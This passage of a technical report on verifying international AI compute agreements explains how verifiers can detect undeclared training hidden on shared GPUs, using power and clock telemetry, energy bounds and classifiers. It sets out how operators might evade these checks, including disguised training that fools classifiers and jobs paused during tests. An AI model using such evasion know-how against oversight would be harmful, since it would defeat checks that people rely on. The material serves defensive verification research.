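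This residual includes power that the activity readings don't account for, for example because the operator understated them or left out an instance. If the readings are accurate, it can miss training inside the serving instance, because the training raises the measured activity and the raw estimate along with the total, so the residual barely changes. To detect that training, the verifier can calculate the activity that the declared load should cause and use it in the model in place of the readings. The residual then includes the power of all undeclared work, whichever instance it runs in.

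Either version needs a total that the operator can't alter, so it should come from an off-chip probe if the operator might be hostile.

### Divide power without MIG

The IBM researchers expect their method to need few changes for MPS and time-slicing, but they tested it only on MIG. Without separate activity readings for each job, the method has much less data for dividing the power. Monitoring tools can also make a single reading look like several. In the NVIDIA forum thread *DCGM-Exporter*, a user describes two containers that shared a Blackwell GB10 by time-slicing. The tool listed power, temperature and utilization figures for each container, but both sets were copies of the whole-chip readings. A verifier who mistook one set for the serving job's own readings would count the hidden training's power as part of serving.

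If the jobs take turns, the verifier can compare total power with a record of when each job ran. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) describes FaasMeter, which uses the schedules and utilization of short cloud programs to divide a whole machine's power among them. Such methods need a true energy measurement for calibration. They also need an accurate schedule, which a hostile operator may not provide.

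FaasMeter divides the power by a rule called the Shapley value. For two jobs, each job's share is the average of two amounts: the power it draws when it runs alone, and the power it adds when the other job is already running. Suppose the raw estimates in the first example are right, so the jobs draw 100 and 200 watts of active power alone and 215 together. The two shares are:

- (100 + 15) / 2 = 57.5 watts
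- (200 + 115) / 2 = 157.5 watts

Rescaling gave 72 and 143 watts. Both divisions add up to 215 watts and both are reasonable, but they differ by 14 watts for each job. More accurate sensors wouldn't show which is right, because the divisions differ in how they split the power the jobs use jointly.

For a verifier, it is more useful to know how far total power would fall if a job stopped. In this example, stopping the larger job would cut the total by 115 watts, less than either rule assigns to it. The verifier can measure this drop if the operator agrees to pause the job.

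The same problem arises within the declared service, because requests that run together share some of the energy they use. *JouleShare* (2026) measured the energy of every subset of requests in a batch to get exact Shapley shares, and found that dividing energy in proportion to token count assigns too much to requests with long prompts. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) found that each step uses a shared amount of energy, mostly to read the weights, plus an amount that each request adds. A verifier therefore can't predict the power of a declared load from a fixed energy per token, and has to account for how many requests the server handled together.

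### Neighbours share a power cap and a clock

Once a GPU reaches its power cap, adding another job lowers its clock speed instead of raising its total power draw. This is called throttling. Schieffer and colleagues recorded throttling on an H100 with a 700-watt cap, with one job on the whole chip and then with seven copies of that job in seven MIG instances.

| Workload | One job on the whole chip | Seven jobs in seven instances |
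|---|---|---|
| Quantum simulation, limited by memory | Reaches 700 W; clock falls from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz | At most 670 W; no throttling |
| Training a small language model | 500–650 W; no throttling | Exceeds 700 W; periodic throttling |

The simulation drew less power when divided because MIG limits each instance's memory bandwidth, while the training jobs together drew more. A verifier can't assume that a fuller chip draws more power, or that one job's power stays the same when another starts.

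A cap may also explain why total power on the 250-watt A100 described earlier barely rose once jobs filled four of its seven slices. If hidden training then started on the other three slices at the same activity level, the rescaling formula would assign it about three sevenths of the active power, even though stopping it would hardly change the total. According to *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs*, replacing one large instance on that chip with several small ones of the same total size changed power by at most 10%.

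Near the cap, the verifier should monitor clock speed as well as power. If an H100 with a 700-watt cap is throttling because of power, but the declared serving alone should draw about 400 watts, then about 300 watts are unexplained, even if total power has stayed constant for hours. The verifier also needs to rule out throttling caused by heat and check the cap itself, since an administrator can lower it.

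In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two image-recognition processes on separate SMs of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. As power approached the device's 20-watt limit, the clock suddenly dropped to about half its maximum and the processes missed deadlines. The researchers then used a Jetson Orin AGX, which has a 50-watt limit, with the same number of SMs per process and the clock fixed at the Nano's maximum, and nearly all the missed deadlines disappeared. The AGX also has more memory bandwidth, so power may not be the only reason.

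Under MPS, how the operator divides the SMs also affects the clock. In *PEACE*, Han, Subhedar and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of jobs on a V100 under various power caps and found the resulting clock speed hard to predict. The best division of SMs also changed with the clock. When one pair combined language model training with an image classifier serving requests, total throughput was highest with 10% of the SMs assigned to training at 300 MHz and 90% at 1,500 MHz. An honest operator may therefore have a good reason to change the division after the cap changes.

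Han and colleagues accurately predicted the chip's total power from a short recording of each job running alone (about a minute for a deep-learning job). Their models don't estimate each job's share, but a verifier could use a similar model to test whether the declared jobs account for the total. The model would have to cover the power cap and SM division in use, because a prediction for one combination may not hold for another.

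### Does slower serving reveal a neighbour?

A hidden job can also slow the declared service, which a verifier can measure with test requests. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati and colleagues, 2025) measured such delays on an H100 serving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model first ran beside a kernel that did almost nothing except wait for about 10 milliseconds at a time, and the 90th-percentile time between tokens rose from 7.53 to 16.56 milliseconds.

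The delay came from a shortage of registers, the small, fast memory that holds the data of running threads. Each SM has 65,536 registers. One of the decoding kernels needed 64,512 on an SM where the waiting kernel already held 2,048, so decoding couldn't continue until the waiting kernel finished. Another job can therefore slow serving to less than half its speed while doing almost no arithmetic. A delay suggests that another job is present but doesn't show how much that job computes.

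Separate SMs reduced the interference but didn't remove it. Elvinger and colleagues gave the model 64 SMs and used the other 68 for a program that copied data in memory.

| Share of memory bandwidth used by the copying program | 90th-percentile time between tokens |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 16.9 ms |
| 27% | 17.6 ms |
| 51% | 18.4 ms |
| 69% | 19.9 ms |
| 81% | 22.0 ms |

The model took 14.2 milliseconds when it had the whole chip, so confining it to 64 SMs slowed it by 19% even with the neighbour idle. A verifier needs a baseline with the same division of SMs, or the slowdown from a harmless reservation will look like interference. Training reuses data from memory more than a copying program does, so its forward and backward passes may delay decoding less than the last rows suggest. The optimizer update uses memory heavily and may delay decoding more.

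How much a job slows also depends on the sharing mode. *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025) ran up to twelve copies of a training job on one A100. With time-slicing, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. With MPS, it hardly grew at all, because each copy used only a small part of the chip. A small hidden training job could therefore cause obvious delays under time-slicing but almost none under MPS.

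Delays under MPS reveal little about how the operator has divided the SMs. *UniPipe* (2026) tested several divisions between an inference process and a training process, from 90:10 to 10:90, and the share of missed deadlines didn't change significantly. The processes still competed for memory and for the path that launches kernels. Running both jobs inside a single process reduced missed deadlines by up to about 18%, and this arrangement is also the hardest to find in a process list.

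Of the three sharing methods, MIG leaves the least interference to measure. On an A100 with two equal instances, Martín and colleagues found that a medium-sized image model missed almost no deadlines under MIG, more under MPS and the most under ordinary sharing. Larger models missed some deadlines even under MIG when requests came quickly. The instances still share the connection to the host and part of the hardware that translates memory addresses (*An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs*, 2025). Even small delays can reveal a lot about a workload. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used delays in a shared mechanism on a GH200 to identify which language model was running in another MIG instance, with about 90% accuracy.

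#### Other causes of slow serving

Serving can slow down just as much when nothing else runs on the GPU. The host's processor prepares work for the GPU, and other programs on the host can delay this. In *Blink* (2026), a file-compression program on the host of an H100 cut the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 3.8. It also made the 99th-percentile wait for the first token up to 139 times as long. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) tested eight programs on the host. A web server reduced throughput by 78.8%, while another compression program reduced it by only 5.4%.

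The service's own users can cause delays too. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) found that on an H100 with 200 conversations in progress, one new prompt of 1,024 tokens slowed decoding in the other conversations by about 48%. Adding the same number of tokens to an existing conversation slowed decoding by only about 2%. Prompts of 32,000 tokens made decoding take three to four times as long.

Power and activity readings can help the verifier tell these causes apart. If other programs on the host delay the GPU's work, the GPU waits more and its power should fall. A hidden job on the GPU should keep power and activity above what the declared load explains, unless the chip has reached its cap.

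| Cause of the delay | What the verifier should expect |
|---|---|
| Another job on the GPU | More power or activity than the declared load explains; at the cap, a lower clock |
| Other programs on the host | Less GPU activity and power; a busy host processor |
| Long prompts from users | Short periods of high tensor activity that match the times and lengths of requests |
| A lower power cap, or heat | A lower clock, with a changed cap or a high temperature |

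The verifier can rule out differences between prompts by taking the service offline for a few minutes and sending it the same set of requests twice, first with the chip as the operator normally runs it and then after a restart with only the declared program. Any difference in delay must then come from the machine. The operator could pause a hidden job during the first run, so the verifier should also send some of the same requests at unannounced times during normal service and compare their delays with those from periods of similar load.

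## Bound the hidden computation from total energy

Dividing a power reading between jobs requires a model of each job's power. A verifier can avoid this by estimating the most undeclared computation, of any kind, that could have run without making the chip's total energy look suspicious. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a formula for this limit and measured its terms on NVIDIA A100s. They found that total energy rules out very little hidden computation on its own, but much more when the verifier knows how the declared work ran.

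### Why one energy total fits many workloads

The chip's power has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is mainly idle power. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts are enough for 100 trillion operations per second if each operation takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 200 trillion if each takes 1 picojoule.

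The energy per operation isn't a fixed property of the chip. A circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and the amount grows with the square of the voltage. The cost of an operation therefore depends on how much circuitry it involves, how many bits change and how high the voltage is. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices of one size on an A100 under different conditions:

| What changes | Highest cost relative to lowest |
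|---|---:|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5× |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88× |
| Whether the data stay in the chip's cache | 1.04× |
| Voltage | about 1.5× (estimate) |

The last figure is an estimate because voltage follows clock speed, and the researchers couldn't set the clock on their machine. They assumed the voltage can vary by 10% either way, which gives (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5. The cache had little effect because matrix multiplication reuses its data many times. The effect should be larger for decode, which reuses data much less.

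A GPU's power also depends on the values it processes, even when the operations are the same. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) found that changing only the numbers in two matrices changed an A100's power by up to 38%. Power was lower when many values were zero or had similar bits, probably because fewer bits flipped. A V100 and an H100 showed the same trends. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found differences of up to 67% on an A100 with a different matrix benchmark.

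Across all the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. The same energy total can therefore come from very different amounts of computation, depending on how much energy each operation uses. A longer recording averages out random noise in the meter but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### Two limits on hidden work

The derivation assumes that the meter readings are genuine and that the chip performed all the declared operations. The operator may choose everything else, including the clock speed and the kind of hidden work.

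Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only if the total is higher than honest work could explain. The highest honest total is the declared operations at their highest plausible cost, plus the highest plausible overhead. But the declared work may have run at its lowest cost, with the lowest overhead. Hidden work could then use the difference without causing an alarm. This gives the energy limit:

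hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of their cost + range of overhead energy) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

More declared work raises this limit, because the verifier is then unsure about more energy.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Let capacity be the number of operations that the chip could perform during the measurement at its peak speed in the declared number format, and let *h* be the share of capacity that the declared work uses. At most 1 − *h* of the time is then free. The hidden work may use a faster format, however. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but 624 trillion 8-bit ones. If γ is the ratio of the two speeds, here 2, the time limit is:

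hidden operations / capacity ≤ (1 − *h*) × γ

The bound is the smaller of the two limits. It can be greater than 1 because capacity is measured in operations in the declared format, and the hidden operations may run faster.

In a round-number example, a chip can perform 100 trillion declared operations per second, or 200 trillion in the faster format. Each declared operation uses 1 to 2 picojoules, each hidden one uses at least 0.5, and the overhead is uncertain by 10 watts.

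At 10% declared utilization, the chip performs 10 trillion declared operations per second, which use between 10 and 20 watts. That range leaves 10 watts uncertain, and the overhead adds another 10. Hidden computation could use those 20 watts to perform 40 trillion operations per second. The chip's free time would allow 180 trillion, so energy is the tighter constraint and limits hidden computation to 0.4 of capacity.

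At 90% utilization, the declared work uses between 90 and 180 watts. The uncertainty is now 100 watts, enough for 200 trillion hidden operations. But only a tenth of the time is free, so the chip can run at most 20 trillion, and the bound is 0.2.

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

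The bound is highest where the two limits meet, at 45% in this example. The operator chooses the utilization, so a verifier who wants a guarantee for every load has to use this worst case.

### The bound on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues needed three measurements to calculate the bound for an A100:

- Declared 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values.
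- The idle chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Allowing for a 5% meter error, the overhead is uncertain by 41 watts.
- A hidden operation costs at least 0.51 picojoules in 8-bit format and 0.76 in 16-bit format. To find these values, the researchers added increasing amounts of work to a fixed load and measured how much the total energy rose.

If the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the worst case is at a declared utilization of 42%. The energy meter then can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could perform in the declared format if it did nothing else. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66 times as many.

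These figures may overstate how much hidden work an operator could do. They assume that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as they can at the same time, which may not be possible. They also use the chip's published peak speeds, and the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91 with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached.

The researchers tested how much an operator could hide in practice by running undeclared work on another A100 and checking whether the total energy still passed the verifier's test. They hid 0.41 of capacity at a declared utilization of about 22%, where the formula gives a bound of 0.72. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and being able to hide even 0.41 is a serious weakness.

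The upper figure depends on the verifier having already confirmed the declared number format. The clock stayed within about 3% of one speed during the tests of declared work, so an operator who can change the clock speed could widen the range of energy use and raise the bound. The formula also covers only a single chip. In a data center, the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over many chips, and nobody has yet worked out a precise bound for that case.

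### What tightens the bound

Each row of the table adds one piece of knowledge to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Bound, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---:|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| What that work costs, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a tested transformer layer | 0.071 |
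| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running removes most of the uncertainty about the declared work, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it. Otherwise, the voltage could account for a 1.5-fold difference in energy use, and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues see three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the data center could hold the clock at a fixed speed, or an antenna near the machine could pick up the signal the clock gives off. None of these is ready to use against a hostile operator, so the three lower rows describe what a future verifier might achieve.

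The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator's hidden computation is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation is for multiplying matrices of zeros, which has no practical use. The researchers also measured one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B as it processed real text in 8-bit format. In the two configurations they tested, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. Some other useful computation might need less energy per operation, and they didn't measure a training step. A verifier concerned with training should measure one before relying on this row.

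The verifier could instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as most serious training on an A100 would. This lowers the first row from 1.16 to 0.66 and the second from 0.34 to 0.23. The assumption can't be combined with the two lower rows, which are based on the energy used by 8-bit work. It is also less safe on newer chips, which can train in 8-bit floating point.

In the last row, about 70% of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would reduce the bound to about 0.03.

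At 1.16 of capacity, one A100 could reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^22 operations through hidden computation in about 11 months. At 0.059, it would need 17 years. But ten thousand A100s that each hid 0.059 of capacity could pass the 10^24 threshold in about two months, if they could work together on one model. Even the tightest bound is therefore too loose for an operator with many chips.

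### Re-run the declared work

The verifier can re-run declared work and compare the results to check that the work is genuine, which the bound assumes. Measuring the energy of the re-run also shows how much the work should use. Baker and colleagues treat confirming declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate goals, but here the second depends on the first. An operator who declares work that never ran can use all the energy and time set aside for it to do hidden work.

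Rounding differences can change a language model's answer, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the verifier can still reproduce the output exactly, even across several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The verifier must know the operator's hardware, software versions, model weights and way of splitting the model between chips. It also needs the number of requests processed together, which the operator would have to log because it changes constantly during serving. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that replays the model with the same random choices and allows for small numerical differences. The researchers haven't tested it on speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up replies.

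The greater obstacle is secrecy. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that re-running a model requires its weights, the text of the conversation and the random seed used to generate the reply. An operator may refuse to hand over its weights, and users may object to sharing their conversations. One answer, proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to re-run a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak it, though the paper calls such a data center "a tall order."

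A zero-knowledge proof could confirm a result without revealing the weights. But the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes about 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, and it proves a simplified version of the model rather than the one that ran. The proof also wouldn't show how much energy the work should have taken.

The energy comparison requires the verifier's chip to use about as much energy per operation as the operator's. The bound of 0.34 assumes that the two differ by about 0.05 picojoules per operation. This is plausible for chips of the same model, because Kimpson and colleagues found that three more A100s were within 2–3% of the first in energy per operation. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, the bound rises to about 0.54.

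The overhead may vary more between machines. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an idle power of 78 watts on an H100 machine with a fixed clock and 126 watts on the study's other H100 machines. This 48-watt difference is larger than the whole range of overhead in the A100 tests, so the verifier should measure the overhead on the operator's own machine.

The laboratory tests used NVIDIA's built-in energy counter. If the operator is hostile, the verifier needs an external meter, which may also measure power-supply losses and cooling energy. For every 10 watts of extra uncertainty, the operator could hide about 20 trillion more 8-bit operations per second on an A100, or 6% of its capacity.

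### Apply the bound to a chip that mostly decodes

Kimpson and colleagues tested matrix multiplications that keep the tensor cores busy. The calculation below is this report's own extension of their method to a chip that mostly decodes.

An A100 decoding one request at a time uses about 0.6% of its peak arithmetic speed, according to figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) found that the main matrix multiplications during decode on an H100 with up to eight requests ran at 6.5–12.7% of the SMs' peak throughput, and much of that was padding. At such low utilization, energy rather than time sets the bound on hidden computation. With a declared utilization of 10%, the A100 formula gives a bound of about 0.47.

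But the energy-per-operation figures in that formula don't fit decode. Wang and colleagues measured about 350 watts on an A100 serving the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B to one user at a time. Reading the weights for each token takes about 32 milliseconds, so the chip performs only about 2 trillion useful operations per second. Subtracting idle power leaves almost 140 picojoules per operation, over sixty times the highest 16-bit figure in the matrix tests. Most of the energy presumably goes into moving data.

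It is therefore better to predict the power of honest serving directly. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that does this from the model's size, the number of active requests, their length and the chip's settings. Its median error was 2.7%, but about a third of the runs were off by more than 5%. Suppose the verifier can predict the 350 watts to within 5% either way. Honest readings then cover a range of 35 watts, and hidden work could use all of it:

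| Cost of a hidden operation | Trillion hidden operations per second | Share of the A100's capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.51 pJ (8-bit minimum) | 69 | 22% |
| 0.76 pJ (16-bit minimum) | 46 | 15% |
| 2.53 pJ (tested transformer layer) | 14 | 4% |

If the verifier considers only idle arithmetic, training at half of peak speed could use almost 50% of this chip's capacity. A good prediction of honest power reduces that to 22% or less.

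The prediction depends on details that the operator would have to report truthfully:

- **Requests running together.** Wang and colleagues found that the energy per token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as the number of requests rose from 1 to 256.
- **Time spent serving.** When requests are rare, the chip returns to idle between them. If the verifier is unsure about a tenth of the serving time, the uncertainty grows by about 28 watts, which nearly doubles the shares in the table.
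- **Clock speed.** On an H100 that served three models, average power rose from 184 to 535 watts between the lowest and highest clock settings.

Under time-slicing, hidden work can run only when decode isn't running, because decode holds the whole chip during its turn, even while the tensor cores wait for memory. If decode takes 95% of the time, even fast 8-bit hidden work can't exceed 10% of capacity. Under MPS, a hidden job can compute while decode waits for memory, so the verifier can't use decode's share of the time to tighten the limit on hidden work.

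### Why a weak limit on quantity doesn't prevent detection

The bound depends only on total energy, so it is the same for a chip that draws a steady 300 watts and one that alternates between 200 and 400 watts every second. But training repeats the same steps, which can make power rise and fall in a regular pattern. A verifier can recognize this pattern without knowing how much energy each operation takes.

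Kimpson detected hidden training with a probe that responds only to rapid changes in current and has no voltage reading, so it couldn't have measured total energy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) likewise uses the regular timing of training steps to detect training in a whole data center's power draw. Such a pattern can show that training took place even if the energy total is too uncertain to show how much.

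## Look for the pattern of training with a classifier

Average readings often can't distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari compared the arithmetic intensity (operations performed per byte moved) of training on an H100 with that of 286 setups of other AI work, mostly inference. About 35% of those setups fell within the range of training.

Changes over time are more informative, because training repeats a sequence of phases that serving doesn't have. A classifier can learn to recognize this sequence from labelled recordings. Rahman and Tajdari built one using the chip's telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp built one using an off-chip probe. Both worked well on chips running one job, but sharing a chip changes the pattern they detect.

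### What training leaves in the readings

Wang and colleagues recorded power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. After startup, fine-tuning settled into a loop. Power was high for a short period during the forward pass and for a longer, more variable period during the backward pass, and then the optimizer update followed. Many programs process several small batches before each update (gradient accumulation), which puts smaller cycles inside each large one. When a program saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model's current state), computation mostly paused and power dropped sharply.

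A step of a large training run often takes about a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for language models on H100s. Step length also drifts during a run, for example when one GPU overheats and the others must wait for it. A test for one exact frequency can therefore miss training.

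Serving can also produce a repeating power pattern. If a server always has the same number of requests in progress and all the replies are about equally long, many requests finish together and new ones start together. With 500-token replies at 20 milliseconds per token, power would rise and fall about every ten seconds. Real users send requests of different lengths at irregular times, which breaks up this rhythm, but an operator's own load test might show it clearly.

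Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because it adds a backward pass, but it doesn't draw three times as much power. Wang and colleagues found that power levels off as a GPU approaches its limit, after which extra work mainly takes more time. Total energy over a window is therefore more useful than peak power. Rahman and Tajdari gave their classifier this total, along with the correlation between power and memory use.

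A training program typically allocates memory for gradients, activations and the optimizer's averages during its first steps and then keeps it, so memory use climbs and levels off. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much memory use changed over the first 30 seconds and how long it took to level off. A serving program that reserves memory for future conversations can produce a similar curve, and a verifier who starts watching after training has begun sees only a flat line.

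**The optimizer dip.** The optimizer update briefly draws less power than the forward and backward passes before it. If an update halves the power for 40 milliseconds, a one-second average falls by 2%. Yang, Adámek and Armour found that power readings on the A100 and H100 are slow and incomplete, so they can miss the dip. A fast probe can record it directly.

### How sharing changes the pattern

Time-slicing interrupts training many times within each step. In *Berth*, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how a data-center GPU switches between ordinary processes. By default, a turn lasts about 2 milliseconds and a switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The chip also switches early when a process runs out of work. One image-recognition request kept the GPU busy for only 68% of the 5.3 milliseconds it took, and a waiting training job could use the gaps. Slow power readings average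 over many turns, so the optimizer dip looks longer and shallower.

Under MIG and MPS, training and serving can run at the same time, so training's power pattern adds to the power that serving draws. The addition is only approximate, because *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* showed that two jobs can draw less power together than the sum of their separate readings.

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that training alone on the chip spends 460 milliseconds on the forward and backward passes at 600 watts, then 40 milliseconds on the update at 300 watts. Serving alone draws a steady 350 watts, and the idle chip draws 100. In the MIG row, training has three of the seven compute slices, and each job has half the memory bandwidth. The row assumes that active power falls in proportion to compute during the passes, and in proportion to bandwidth during the update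 and serving.

| Arrangement | Time between updates | Length of the dip | Power before the dip | Power during the dip | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training alone | 0.5 s | 40 ms | 600 W | 300 W | 50% |
| Time-slicing, half the time for training | 1.0 s | 80 ms | 475 W | 325 W | 32% |
| Time-slicing, a fifth of the time for training | 2.5 s | 200 ms | 400 W | 340 W | 15% |
| MIG | 1.15 s | 80 ms | 440 W | 325 W | 26% |

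Real serving power varies, which can make a single dip hard to pick out. In the MIG row, for example, the dip is about 115 watts deep, and serving power might vary randomly with a standard deviation of 100 watts. Averaging the readings around each of 25 successive updates would reduce that random variation to 20 watts, and the dip would stand out after about half a minute of recording.

This averaging works only if the verifier can line up the updates, and sharing can make their timing irregular. Under MPS, the jobs compete for SMs and memory bandwidth, so a training step takes longer when serving is busy. A scheduler that puts serving first has a similar effect. If serving's share of the chip's time rises from 20% to 60%, a training step that would take half a second on an unshared chip goes from about 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. MIG should keep the timing most regular, because neither job can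 use the other's SMs or bandwidth.

Even under MIG, the power cap can make the training pattern harder to see. Schieffer and colleagues saw throttling when they trained seven small models in seven instances of an H100. Suppose two jobs would together draw 780 watts without a cap, and 665 watts during the training job's update. If the chip is capped at 700 watts, the recorded power falls by 35 watts during the update instead of 115. The clock speed should rise at the same time, so a verifier should look for the repeating step in both clock speed and power.

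Time-slicing may also leave its own pattern in the chip's power draw. If turns last 2 milliseconds, two busy jobs each get about 250 turns a second. If the jobs draw different amounts of power, a fast probe should record the alternation, but NVML and DCGM are far too slow to do so. The pattern would be evidence of a second job, but not of training. Neither classifier study tested for this pattern.

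Sharing affects the memory plateau least, because the memory of two jobs adds up. Full training needs the same amount of memory whether it runs all the time or a fifth of the time. LoRA, however, may add too little memory to notice.

### A classifier based on telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. The nine NVML readings described earlier, taken once a second, cover about 117 GPU-hours of these runs.

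Their program divides each recording into windows and calculates 166 features for each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power or the spread of memory use. Others measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading matches itself after a delay. For example, a power pattern that repeats every ten seconds has a high autocorrelation at a delay of ten seconds.

A random forest, here made up of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varies by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' results. Rahman and Tajdari propose using two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second separates training from other AI work. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't hide training just by lowering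 them.

Many training steps are too short to show up correctly at one reading per second. A repeating 1.25-second step, for example, looks like a five-second cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* found in simulations that tracking steps of about a second requires at least two readings per second. The telemetry classifier therefore has to rely more on other features, such as memory use, when steps are fast.

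With 30-second windows, the classifier was still right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together, so they never trained the classifier on part of a run and tested it on the rest.

#### Results on disguised training

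The training runs included 421 that were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, adding the new examples to the classifier's training data after each round. Once trained on a family, the classifier detected further examples of it every time.

A real operator might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family of disguises at a time, fitted the classifier to the remaining data and measured how often it detected the missing family. The table compares these results with those of a classifier fitted without any disguises.

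| Class of disguise | Detection with no disguised examples | Detection with that family left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changing how heavily training uses the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | At least 99.6% |
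| Using knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average detection rate on unseen families was 95.2% without the last row and 92.2% with it. Training the classifier on other disguises therefore helped a great deal, but not equally for every class.

In the last round, the people designing the disguises could examine the classifier. Average detection was 87% for full fine-tuning and 43% for LoRA. Before Rahman and Tajdari added examples from this round, the classifier had detected as little as 6% of some disguised runs. A verifier should therefore keep the details of its classifier secret and update it regularly.

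Training on several GPUs was much easier to detect, probably because the GPUs have to exchange data at every step. The tests covered up to eight GPUs in one machine. Larger runs also need traffic between machines, which could give the verifier more evidence.

Some disguises left traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power with a smart plug while running 49 workloads. The computer drew 68–80 watts beyond the GPU's reported power during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts beyond it during four families of disguises, because those kept the CPU busy. A verifier who also measures the computer's total power could catch some training that the GPU's telemetry misses.

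None of the runs in the main text or the appendix used MIG or MPS. The closest cases disguise training by mixing or alternating it with other work on one GPU. They show that the classifier can often detect training that occupies only part of a window, but not how it performs with two independent jobs. Rahman and Tajdari also name inference for many users at once as a gap in their data. This is the normal load of a commercial serving chip.

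### A classifier based on an off-chip probe

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the supply current of one H200 about 10 million times a second, in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation ten times each. Another 680 recordings contain disguised training.

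Their classifier also uses two random forests in sequence, but its 30 features all come from a single signal. Most of the features describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. Nearly all of that strength was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current.

The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Labelling every recording as training would have given 55% accuracy. The classifier detected 94–100% of ordinary training, depending on the model.

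Gargiulo and Kulp tested four classes of disguise. The middle column shows how well a classifier fitted only to ordinary recordings detected each class, and the last column shows how well it did when also fitted to examples of the other three.

| Class of disguise | Ordinary examples only | Other disguises added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% |
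| Mixing full fine-tuning with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

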